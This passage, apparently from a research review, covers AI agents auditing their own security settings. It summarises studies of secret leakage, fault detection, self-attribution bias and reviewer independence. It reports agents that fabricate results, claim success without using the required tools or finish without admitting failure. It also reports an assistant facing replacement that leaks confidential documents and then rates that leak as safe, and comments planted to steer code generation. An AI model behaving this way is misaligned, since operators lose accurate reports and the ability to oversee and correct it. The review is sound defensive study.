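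Asking the operator would not have helped either, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Both would presumably have confirmed that the machines were offline. Anthropic thinks that checking every internet path before the evaluations, or watching the logs during them, could have exposed the mistake sooner.

This is Anthropic's own account of six runs on three different exercises, and the company warns against firm conclusions about which model behaves best. Other research gives a more favourable picture of models' awareness in general. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites Needham and colleagues, who found that models can distinguish evaluations from real use significantly more often than chance, even without explicit markers. However, a model that beats chance on average can still be wrong in a case where the mistake has serious consequences.

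### Tests of what agents know about their tools

Several recent test suites measure whether an agent notices that it lacks the tools for a task, which is a simpler kind of self-knowledge. Their results concern tools and completed tasks rather than permissions or network rules, so they are only indirect evidence about self-audits.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents requests for which they have no appropriate tool. An agent should respond without calling a tool, and it fails if it invents one or uses an irrelevant one. Many agents failed even in simple scenarios.

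A correct answer can also hide the fact that an agent lacks a tool it needs. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) withheld tools that were critical for solving tasks from public datasets. The agents often carried on, and sometimes produced the correct output anyway. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 the agent had given a final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorised answers from their training data.

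This result is worrying for audits. An agent asked which address its gateway listens on could answer from its memory of the product's default, and the operator would have no way to know that it hadn't checked. The answer would be right on most machines but wrong on those where somebody had changed the setting.

The case studies in *AgentAbstain* (2026) include more blatant failures. In one, the instructions told Gemini 3 Flash to call a verification tool before continuing. It called no tools, invented quantities of emergency supplies and reported a submission number that did not exist. In another, the researchers removed the tool for reading applications on a student financial-aid portal. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools instead, then presented their conclusions as if they came from the required source. The equivalent in an audit would be an agent that can't start the scanner, reads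 the configuration file itself and reports a clean scan. These individual cases don't show how common the behaviour is, but they are a good reason to check the harness's record of tool calls before accepting that a scan took place.

*StateMirror* (2026) reports the rate of a related error. Of 4,398 coding-agent runs, 43.9% contained at least one hallucinated tool call, which the paper links to agents' poor grounding in their environment. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones. Among runs with such calls, the failed ones averaged 5.3 and the successful ones 3.1. These calls are not always serious. The agent may get an error message and correct itself, as it presumably did in many of the successful runs, but it gets no such message when it writes a wrong statement in an audit report.

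A more capable agent is not necessarily more open about failure. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The stronger, based on qwen3.7-plus, solved 290, and 80.7% of its claims to have finished a task were correct. The weaker, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113, and 44.9% of its claims were correct. But the weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. Two agents are too few to establish a general trend, but an operator who is told "all settings repaired" by a very capable agent should not assume it would have reported a failed repair.

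### The cost of looking

When an agent reads a file, the harness copies the text into the conversation and sends it to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The harness may also keep a transcript. If the file contains a password, the audit therefore creates at least one new copy of the password.

Agents can often read more secrets than their operators realise. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including the files that usually hold cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines. Anthropic leaves it to operators to block access to those locations.

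*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. Udinmwen also reports that an assistant admitted leaking production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. The report credits the case to NordLayer, which sells network security products, so it is a vendor's anecdote and does not show how often this happens. The behaviour is at least plausible, since the agents in *AgentAbstain* also turned to substitutes when a tool was missing.

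Even a file that records approvals can contain secrets. The security company Lakera explains that when a user tells Claude Code to allow a command permanently, the program writes the exact command into a settings file in the project folder. If the command includes a password, the file will contain it too. An auditor has to open this file to learn which commands run without approval.

Lakera searched roughly 46,500 published software packages for this file and found 428 copies, 33 of which (about 8%) contained live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Apiiro, another security company, searched public code on GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the file and 2,539 secrets, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. About 2% of the repositories with the file exposed a secret, a much lower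 rate than Lakera's, but the two companies searched different places and may have counted secrets differently. Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, so the agent had often helped to publish the secret.

Ordinary secret scanners often miss these passwords because they look for typical key formats, and a password inside a saved command may look like any other word. A language model might well do better because it can understand what the command does. But the model has to read the password to find it, which puts the password in the conversation too.

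An agent can avoid much of this by asking narrower questions. To find fault B, the key file that every account on the home server can read, it only needs to check the file's permissions, not open the file. For fault E, reading the token would probably not show what rights it has. When the agent needs to know what a file contains, a small program can list the names of the settings and mask their values before the model sees them.

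If a secret gets into the conversation anyway, the operator should replace it. Deleting the original file is not enough, because Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and the notes that agents write for the next session. An audit report that quotes a password as proof of a fault creates another copy of it.

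## How well models find security faults, including their own

An agent that can read its settings must still recognise which ones are faulty. Most tests of this skill use program code. Some use infrastructure files, which specify how software should set up servers and are more like an agent's configuration than anything else tested. An agent auditing itself must also judge its own work as strictly as anyone else's, and researchers have tested this on code and on simulated actions such as sending email.

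### Code that a model wrote and then reviewed

Blain and Noiseux (*Broken by Default*, 2026) had language models write code for security-sensitive tasks and then asked each model to review its own faulty code. They established that the code was faulty using Z3, a program that checks whether any input satisfies a mathematical condition. A typical fault is a C function that reserves memory for n numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, if n is slightly above a billion, n times 4 wraps around to a tiny value, so the function reserves far too little memory and writes past the end of it. Z3 can produce such an n, which proves that the overflow is possible under the arithmetic the researchers assumed.

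In this part of the study, five models wrote 250 programs, and Z3 proved 90 of them faulty. One review failed for technical reasons. The models recognised 70 of the other 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%). Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, Llama 3.3 70B 14 of 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 of 18, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13 of 19 and GPT-4o 12 of 18. The ranking means little because each model reviewed only a few programs, and each reviewed different ones.

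The models reviewed only faulty code, so the study could not measure their false-alarm rate. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%, and nothing in the results distinguishes Mistral Large from such a model. Blain and Noiseux found the faults with an analysis tool from Cobalt AI, which they founded.

Still, the models did far better than conventional code scanners. Six scanners, including Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged only two of the 90 proven faults, both times because of a different suspicious function in the same program. The faults depend on arithmetic, and the scanners had no suitable rule for that.

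### Why recognising a fault does not prevent writing it

The models that recognised most of these faults had also written them. Blain and Noiseux's tool found at least one fault in 64.8% of the 250 programs. When they told the models to follow security best practices, the rate fell only to 60.8%. (Their headline comparison sets the 78.7% against a fault rate of 55.8%, but that rate comes from a later set of 500 tasks and seven models.)

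Blain and Noiseux suspect that the training data is the cause. Most C code on the internet lacks the overflow check, so a model asked to write a function tends to omit it too. A review is also a narrower task, because the model is asked about security and doesn't have to produce working code. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

Models can write insecure code even when their reasoning mentions security. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, whose complete reasoning could be read, on 173 programming tasks. Depending on the model, 13.2% to 35.6% of the working programs failed the security tests on one benchmark, and 42.6% to 61.3% failed on the other. Among runs whose reasoning mentioned security, 5.4% to 61.1% still ended in insecure code. The study counted any use of words like "secure" or "vulnerability" as a mention, which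 is a crude measure of thinking about security.

In one of their examples, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by a user. Early in its reasoning, it wrote that the characters # and ? would make the prefix invalid. It then drafted a check that rejected only slashes and empty text. When it reread the draft, it didn't return to the problem with # and ?, judged the check sufficient and delivered it unchanged. A user who enters "evil.com#" can therefore redirect the request to evil.com.

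Warnings from an outside scanner helped much more. The SecReason system scans code while the model is drafting it and inserts a short warning into the model's reasoning when the code matches a rule. The researchers tried this with two models on tasks where unassisted runs had introduced faults. The share of runs that delivered secure and working code rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. The researchers had calibrated the rules beforehand, so a less carefully tuned scanner may help less.

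*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) also compared a model's own advice with a scanner's. When models listed likely weaknesses before writing the code, insecure results fell by only 1.9% on average. GPT-4o improved by 12.4%, but smaller models sometimes got slightly worse. When models instead received a scanner's findings after writing the code, GPT-4o's rate of the targeted weakness fell by 7.3%, 15.7% and 8.7% on three benchmarks.

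Self-correction can still help without outside information. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of prompting methods by Tony and colleagues, in which telling a model to criticise and improve its own code gave the best results. An operator therefore has good reason to ask an agent to review settings it has written, rather than assume it already did so while writing them.

### Real faults in one company's code

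These three code studies gave models benchmark tasks. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, instead used confirmed vulnerabilities from the code of their employer, Airbnb. Outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers had found these vulnerabilities. The reviewing agent could browse the code but was given no hint that it contained a fault.

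In 40 cases, the agent saw the code change that had introduced the vulnerability. In 49 cases, it audited the code as it stood just before the company fixed the problem. The results below are for the company's standard prompts.

| Model | Faults found when reviewing a change | Faults found when auditing existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

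Each figure comes from a single run. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on changes is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each agent's findings matched the known vulnerability, which may have biased the results in its favor.

Some of the misses came more from not looking than from a lack of knowledge. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 changes without opening a file. These were mostly small edits, such as a one-line parameter change, a new feature switch or a modified configuration file. This habit is risky when auditing settings, because one line can open a port or switch off a sandbox. When auditing existing code, where the prompt required a survey of the whole codebase, Opus 4.7 used its tools almost three times as often and found about twice the share of faults.

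Sonnet 4.6 often looked in the right place but stopped too early. It sometimes found a security check on a neighbouring function and assumed the check covered the function in question. In another case, it called a missing authorisation check an unconventional way of coding, whereas GPT-5.5 concluded from the same lines that anyone could trigger a privileged operation without logging in. An agent checking the home server would miss fault D in the same way if it stopped at the sandbox options.

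All three models consistently missed some kinds of fault because they lacked information. Finding known flaws in outside libraries requires a database of them, and the code did not show which data fields the company considered internal.

The evaluation doesn't measure false alarms. A finding that matches none of the known vulnerabilities may be a real fault that nobody has reported yet, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not count it as wrong. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known vulnerability in existing code, it still reported five other problems on average. The researchers regard this as good behaviour, and it may be, but an operator would have to investigate each report to learn whether the problem is real. For reviews of changes, the company's prompt told the agent that missing a theoretical problem was better than reporting noise, so some of the misses result from trying to avoid false alarms.

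### Faults in infrastructure files

Infrastructure files contain passwords, network addresses and permissions, which also appear in an agent's settings. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 430 real files for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that set up servers automatically. Human reviewers had found security faults in 341 of them. When the prompt only asked for an analysis from a security perspective, GPT-4o detected the fault in 42% of these files and Gemini in just over half. On short examples from a programming forum, GPT-4o detected 80% and Gemini 71%. The complete files are harder partly because they often contain variables instead of plain values.

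A more detailed prompt told the models to identify the tool, list its typical faults and then look for each one, including in the comments. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 58% to 89%, and Gemini's from 66% to 74%. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), so a high score requires finding most faults and raising few false alarms. These models are old, and newer ones may need less guidance, but an instruction like "check your own security" is much closer to the simple prompt than to the detailed one.

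The averages hide large differences between types of fault. With the detailed prompt on Ansible files, GPT-4o found all eight services that were open to every network, with one false alarm. It found 98 of 109 hard-coded secrets, with about 18 false alarms. For administrator rights granted by default, it found one of five real cases and raised about 14 false alarms, and Gemini did no better. (The false-alarm counts follow from the published percentages.)

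Five cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the false alarms suggest why this fault is difficult to identify. A reviewer can recognise an address open to every network from the line itself. But setting up a server often requires administrator rights, so the reviewer has to know what the task needs before it can call them excessive. Likewise, on the home server, the agent could recognise the open control port (fault A) from the setting itself, but even if someone showed it the rights of the administrator token (fault E), it would still have to know which ones the task needs.

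Rules and models also make different mistakes. *IntelliSA* (2026) describes a system that combines the two. In the paper's preliminary tests, GLITCH, a rule-based scanner for infrastructure files, found 94% of the faults, but only 42% of its alarms were correct. Claude found 62% of them and raised fewer false alarms. This supports using a scanner to find candidates and a model to sort them, as long as the model doesn't discard real faults.

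An agent that secures its own deployment has to repair faults as well as find them. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) tested repairs on 10,000 files for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Given only the faulty file, GPT-5.4 fixed 44% of the faults, the best result among six models. When the prompt named the type of fault, such as a missing network policy, it fixed 90%. A written explanation of the fault added less than one percentage point.

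Repair therefore seems to depend a good deal on knowing what to look for, though the comparison exaggerates how much. The researchers' tools could not parse about 30% of GPT-5.4's results in the hardest condition, against less than 2% once the prompt named the fault.

With the explanation and a program that enforces Kubernetes' official file format, the success rate reached 98.6%. Repairs also created new faults. GPT-5.4 introduced 519 when the prompt named the fault type, but only 79 with the format checker. These counts may be unreliable, because the published numbers of new faults are identical in two conditions for five of the six models, which looks like a copying error.

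Ghorab and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the file had a valid format and three scanners no longer flagged it. They did not run the repaired systems, and they acknowledge that a file can pass these tests and still change how the service behaves.

### Privileges that a task does not need

Some recent research examines whether agents' settings give them more privileges than their tasks require. *CatchBench* (2026) tests methods for detecting excess privileges from an agent's declared settings and a description of its task. It contains 1,187 configurations from six sources.

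*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reproduces results from this benchmark that show how hard the problem is. A combined set of rules reached an F1 score of 0.654, while flagging everything reached 0.601 because many of the configurations do grant too much access. The rules did much better than flagging everything on workflows from the automation tool n8n (0.411 against 0.154), but slightly worse on configurations for MCP servers (0.644 against 0.654).

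The labels used as correct answers are also open to dispute. Language models supplied them for three of the six sources, and *CatchBench* counts a privilege as excessive only if two judges agree that the task does not need it. Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution, but the judges can agree without knowing what the operator wanted.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) shows how many false alarms can result when a tool lacks that knowledge. Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, produced 680 findings on OpenClaw's code. Automatic sorting classified 615 of them (90.4%) as probable false alarms. Most of these concerned the broad privileges of extensions, which OpenClaw's developers grant deliberately. The other 65 findings included 31 confirmed faults and 34 that still needed a person's judgement.

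One way around the problem is to remove a permission and see whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) does this for the instruction files that coding agents read when they open a project, because attackers can use them to make an agent request access it doesn't need. A model translates the file into a list of permissions, and the system runs the same task in a sandbox with and without each one. In the paper's tests, the system detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless files.

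The family could apply the same idea to fault E by creating a token that can only upload backups and checking whether tonight's backup succeeds. The test would miss privileges that the assistant needs only occasionally, such as the right to delete old backups once a year. Somebody would also have to create the token, preferably without the agent's help.

No controlled test of an agent auditing its own live configuration seems to have been published. ClawKeeper, an OpenClaw plugin, does audit and harden the agent it runs in, and Liu and colleagues illustrate it with four case studies. In one, the plugin added security rules to the agent's instruction file, and the agent then refused to reveal credentials. Such a demonstration doesn't show how many faults the audit would miss on an unfamiliar deployment.

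A proper test would plant known faults in some running deployments, leave others sound, and count both missed faults and false alarms. It would also have to record who wrote each setting, because that may affect the agent's judgement.

### The same action, judged as the model's own

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's verdict on an action changes when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. It covered code and simulated computer use, but not configurations.

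For the baseline, the researchers put an action, such as a code patch, in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. They compared this with conversations in which the patch appeared in one of the model's own earlier turns, and with single responses in which the model wrote a patch and then rated it. The study covered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (ten by the paper's count, though it lists eleven).

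One experiment used patches for real programming problems and ran automated tests to establish which ones worked. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well a model separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In new conversations, GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99, which means it ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100) when the patch was in an earlier turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same response. In these two settings, where GPT-5 could see that it had written the patch, its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

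In another experiment, closer to a security audit, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in program files. The comments looked like notes from the maintainer and contained instructions to do something unsafe, such as building a database query from unchecked text. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every patch contained a security fault. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

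In a simulated company, an AI assistant facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Cases where a model rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common.

In the researchers' tests, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before it rated code did not consistently reduce the bias.

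Telling the model who had written the code made little difference either. In new conversations, average ratings generally stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The researchers tried these wordings only in new conversations, so we don't know whether an instruction to be impartial would remove the bias in the conversation where the model wrote the code.

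The cause is unknown. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the human tendency to defend a decision after committing to it, and they stress that a model can show it without planning to deceive. They also cite Tsui and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

### Why tests on fixed examples hide the bias

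Developers usually test whether a model can check code by collecting patches with known faults and counting how many the model catches. People or other models wrote most of these patches. That makes the test repeatable, but it can almost completely hide the bias a model shows when checking its own code.

Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate patches by GPT-5 in the formats that presented them as Claude's own work. The AUROC was 0.99, as good as in a new conversation. This result would mislead a developer into concluding that the format is harmless, because the model's performance can drop to the levels GPT-5 showed when it rates patches it has just written. A rating threshold that the developer chose using GPT-5's patches would then let too many broken patches through.

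This comparison also rules out the possibility that follow-up questions simply produce friendlier ratings than questions in a new conversation, since that should have raised the ratings of everybody's patches. The model seems to recognise its own output in some way, although the effect isn't limited to that. In simulated computer use, models still rated some actions as less risky when the conversation attributed the actions to them, even though the researchers had written all the actions in advance.

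The same problem would affect a vendor who tests an auditing agent on a library of badly configured servers. The test could show how well the agent reads other people's settings, but not how strictly it would judge settings it had just changed. The 78.7% in *Broken by Default* may be too optimistic for a similar reason. Blain and Noiseux gave the models their old code as material for review, which is closer to the baseline than to questioning the models right after they wrote the code.

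### When the bias should matter for settings

Since nobody appears to have measured self-attribution bias on configurations, its importance there has to be inferred from the experiments on code and actions.

This leniency should matter most when an agent judges settings it wrote earlier in the same conversation. Suppose the family asks the assistant to let a laptop in the living room manage it, and the assistant opens the control port without setting a password. If someone then asks, "Is that secure?", the assistant is in the same position as the models that gave lenient ratings in the experiments.

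Firouzi and colleagues describe a similar exchange. ChatGPT received a prompt for an Ansible file with a built-in administrator account and password, a service open to every address and a comment saying that the password should be removed later. It wrote the file without any warning. When the researchers asked directly about the file's security, ChatGPT still did not flag the administrator account or the comment. This is one anecdote, and models also miss these faults in files they did not write, so the bias may not have caused the omissions.

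If a family member wrote the configuration file and the assistant is opening it for the first time, the model receives the text as tool output. This is closer to the baseline, so there is little reason to expect the model to be especially lenient. The assistant may still miss a fault because it lacks skill or information.

The assistant may also have written the file in an earlier conversation. Stating who wrote a file had only a weak effect in the experiments, which suggests that the assistant would judge its own file much as it would a stranger's. But its memory notes might contain its original reasons for a setting, and those could persuade it that the setting is fine. The experiments did not test this.

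A self-audit can also create the conditions for the bias. The assistant may start with settings that a person chose, but once it repairs one, it has chosen the new value itself. Its first finding, that the port is open without a password, deserves more trust than its later claim that the repair made the port secure, so an agent should finish its diagnosis before it changes anything.

The effect of the bias probably also depends on the type of question. An agent can test whether a port requires a password, so it has little room to be lenient. Deciding whether it is acceptable to leave a group chat open while the shell is on requires a judgement about risk, which is the kind of judgement the experiments measured. The bias hardly matters for the cloud token's rights, because even a perfectly strict agent can't judge information it doesn't have.

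It is unclear how the bias develops over a long session. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, whereas an audit may take dozens of steps. They also did not examine whether the bias grows stronger or weaker when earlier parts of a long conversation are replaced with a summary, as some harnesses do.

The researchers consider the failures they found relatively easy to avoid, because an operator can copy the action and the relevant record into a new conversation and ask for the judgement there. Other researchers have tested how much this improves a review overall by comparing same-session, fresh-session and cross-model review. For settings, a new conversation has a drawback, because the family may have explained why the laptop needs access only in the old one. The operator should therefore give the new reviewer a short statement of what the deployment is for, along with the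 settings.

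## When a second reviewer helps

A family that wants more assurance than its assistant's self-audit provides can ask for a second review from the same model in a new conversation, a different model or a person. The second review is useful only if it catches faults the self-audit missed. If two reviewers each find 80% of faults, together they may miss only 4%, or they may still miss 20% because they overlook the same ones.

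### How often both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose the agent misses a fault with probability pA and the reviewer misses it with probability pB. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability pA·pB. But a fault that is hard for one to spot tends to be hard for the other too. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for misses that always coincide.

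To include ρ in the calculation, give the agent and the reviewer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus pA·pB. Each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

If each misses 20% of faults, pA·pB is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16.

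| ρ | Probability that both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% |

If an agent and a reviewer each find 80% of all faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer catches only 40% of the faults the agent missed, leaving 12% of all faults undetected. A reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the agent's could find only 40% of all faults and help just as much. A crude check that works in a different way, such as a scanner, can therefore add as much as another skilled reader.

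Reviewers can also miss the same faults because they inspect the system from the same position, rather than because they reason alike. On the home server, any model that works from inside the machine, whichever company developed it, is likely to miss fault E, the cloud token's administrator rights.

### Why more reviewers of the same kind add so little

For n reviewers whose misses all have the same correlation with one another, a formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of reviewers:

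effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of fully independent reviewers whose average result would be equally reliable. At ρ = 0.5, two reviewers count as 1.33, nine count as 1.8, and no number of reviewers counts as more than 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlapped on a panel of nine language models that judged text. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the confusions on those 51 items came from a shared bias toward seeing a contradiction where there was none. The task did not involve security, but a similar shared bias could also lead nine auditors to accept the same bad setting.

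The effective number describes how reliable an average is, but an operator may care more about the faults that every reviewer misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) analyzes these faults with the common-cause model from reliability engineering. Engineers developed the model for backup systems that can fail together, such as two pumps on the same power supply.

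In this model, a shared cause makes all reviewers miss a fault with probability γ (gamma). If no shared cause is at work, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability q. The probability that k reviewers all miss it is:

γ + (1 − γ)·qᵏ

Suppose again that each reviewer misses 20% of faults, and that half of these misses have a shared cause. Then γ is 0.10 and q is about 0.11. Two reviewers together miss 11.1% of faults and three miss 10.1%, but adding more reviewers can't bring the rate below 10%. If the agent instead had one reviewer whose misses were unrelated to its own, the two would miss only 4%.

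Each component that reviewers share can cause misses. If a shared model causes 5% of faults to escape and shared tools cause 3%, the combined γ is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or just under 8%. Switching to a different model would leave the 3% from the tools.

Ghanem and Al-Bander show that results from pairs of reviewers can't establish how high this floor is in practice. They took reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between their misses, and fitted two models to these figures. In the common-cause model, nine reviewers together still miss 4.6% of faults. In a model where faults vary in difficulty, the nine miss 0.9%, and the figure keeps falling as reviewers are added. Researchers would need panels of at least three reviewers to distinguish between the models.

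Reviewers that share no components can still fail together, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn these ideas into a protocol for auditing agents. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor and on which components the auditor shares with the agent.

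| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model version, prompts, protections, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, protections or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different developer's model and different tools, with at most a shared cloud |
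| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared model; fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat without the agent, using a separate route to the data |

If either side won't disclose which model and tools it uses, the component grade can't exceed 1. The protocol also grades whether anyone could have altered the evidence. It requires a named person, rather than an AI system, to sign the final opinion.

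The overall grade is the lowest of the separate grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the audited agent's own model, the audit gets 0 despite the regulator's authority. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved good report only has to defeat one safeguard. A captured auditor will approve anything, and an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss the same problems the agent did.

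On the home server, a fresh session of the same assistant would get 0 for both control and components. If the family ran a different developer's model instead, the component grade would rise, but the overall grade would stay at 0 because the server's operators would still be reviewing themselves. That 0 seems right if the family wants to vouch for the server to others. If they only want to find faults, it is too low, since they have no reason to deceive themselves and the different model may well find some.

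The rule can also rank audits in the wrong order. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with a very different auditing system and well-protected records gets an overall grade of 1, yet it catches 51.6% of the agent's misses for the kind of fault it handles worst. An audit with grade 2 on every scale catches 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all the grades and treat the lowest as a summary.

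Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional internal audit in which a company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family as the first. They estimate that this audit would catch and report only 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, even among the kinds of fault the audit could in principle detect. They calculated this figure from assumptions rather than measuring it. They assume that the first agent misses 10% of faults and that shared causes account for 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses, so the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human team might find for itself.

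For a model from a different developer, they assume that shared causes account for 46% of misses, which raises the catch rate from 9.9% to 50.9% before any loss in reporting. They derived the 46% from Kohli's panel of judges, so it has some basis in measurement, though on a different task. It is believable that a model from a different developer would catch more, but an operator should not use either catch rate to predict the result of a real audit.

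### An experiment with 150 planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared same-session, fresh-session and cross-model review on the same material: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. All were in Korean and, according to Song's logs, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran 900 review sessions across ten conditions. The material did not include agent configurations.

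In the following results, the reviewers received the same request to find errors, but not the instructions Claude had used to write the material. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Reviewer | Errors found per review | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 27.0% |
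| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 32.1% |

In Song's study, the fresh session did not significantly outperform the same session. But the errors were inserted in separate sessions, so the model had not made them in the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own actions too leniently, and that this self-attribution bias can almost vanish when a test uses material the model didn't produce. Song's result is therefore weak evidence against starting a new conversation, especially when the agent has just chosen the settings under review.

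Asking Claude to check again in the same conversation gave an F1 score of just 21.7%, the only result that differed significantly from the fresh session's. The prompt may explain part of the drop, because it told the model to focus on parts it hadn't criticised before.

A weak second model didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three outside reviewers, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work, and its score fell to 24.0% when it was also given the original instructions. Using a different model made little difference because Gemini found too few errors.

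#### What pairs of reviewers found

The main result is that one fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found more errors than two fresh-session reviews. In the first run, they found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for the two fresh-session reviews, a statistically significant difference.

Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. The formula for joint misses gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.31, so the two models overlooked the same errors more often than chance would predict, but far from always. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors caught only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

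The experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in that run, as many as the two fresh-session reviews combined, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. On the items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance.

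Which model reviewed better also depended on the type of material. On code, Claude's fresh-session reviews had the highest F1 score, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4's best condition. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42.1% to 24.5%. An agent's configuration contains both structured settings and prose instructions, so it isn't obvious which result would apply to it.

Different models also raise different false alarms. Song classified 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms as caused by those models' own training. In most of these, the model claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. An auditor of agent settings could easily make the same mistake, because this software changes every few weeks and another company's model may have no training data about a new option. The agent should look up such an option in the current documentation before it deletes anything.

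#### How far to trust the result

Song is the sole author and relies on baseline sessions from earlier preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining baseline records are unverified. These limitations, all of which Song discloses, weaken every comparison with Claude.

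The experiment's method of counting errors also had problems. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The program may have undercounted the correct findings in the English reviews. The three fresh-session runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors.

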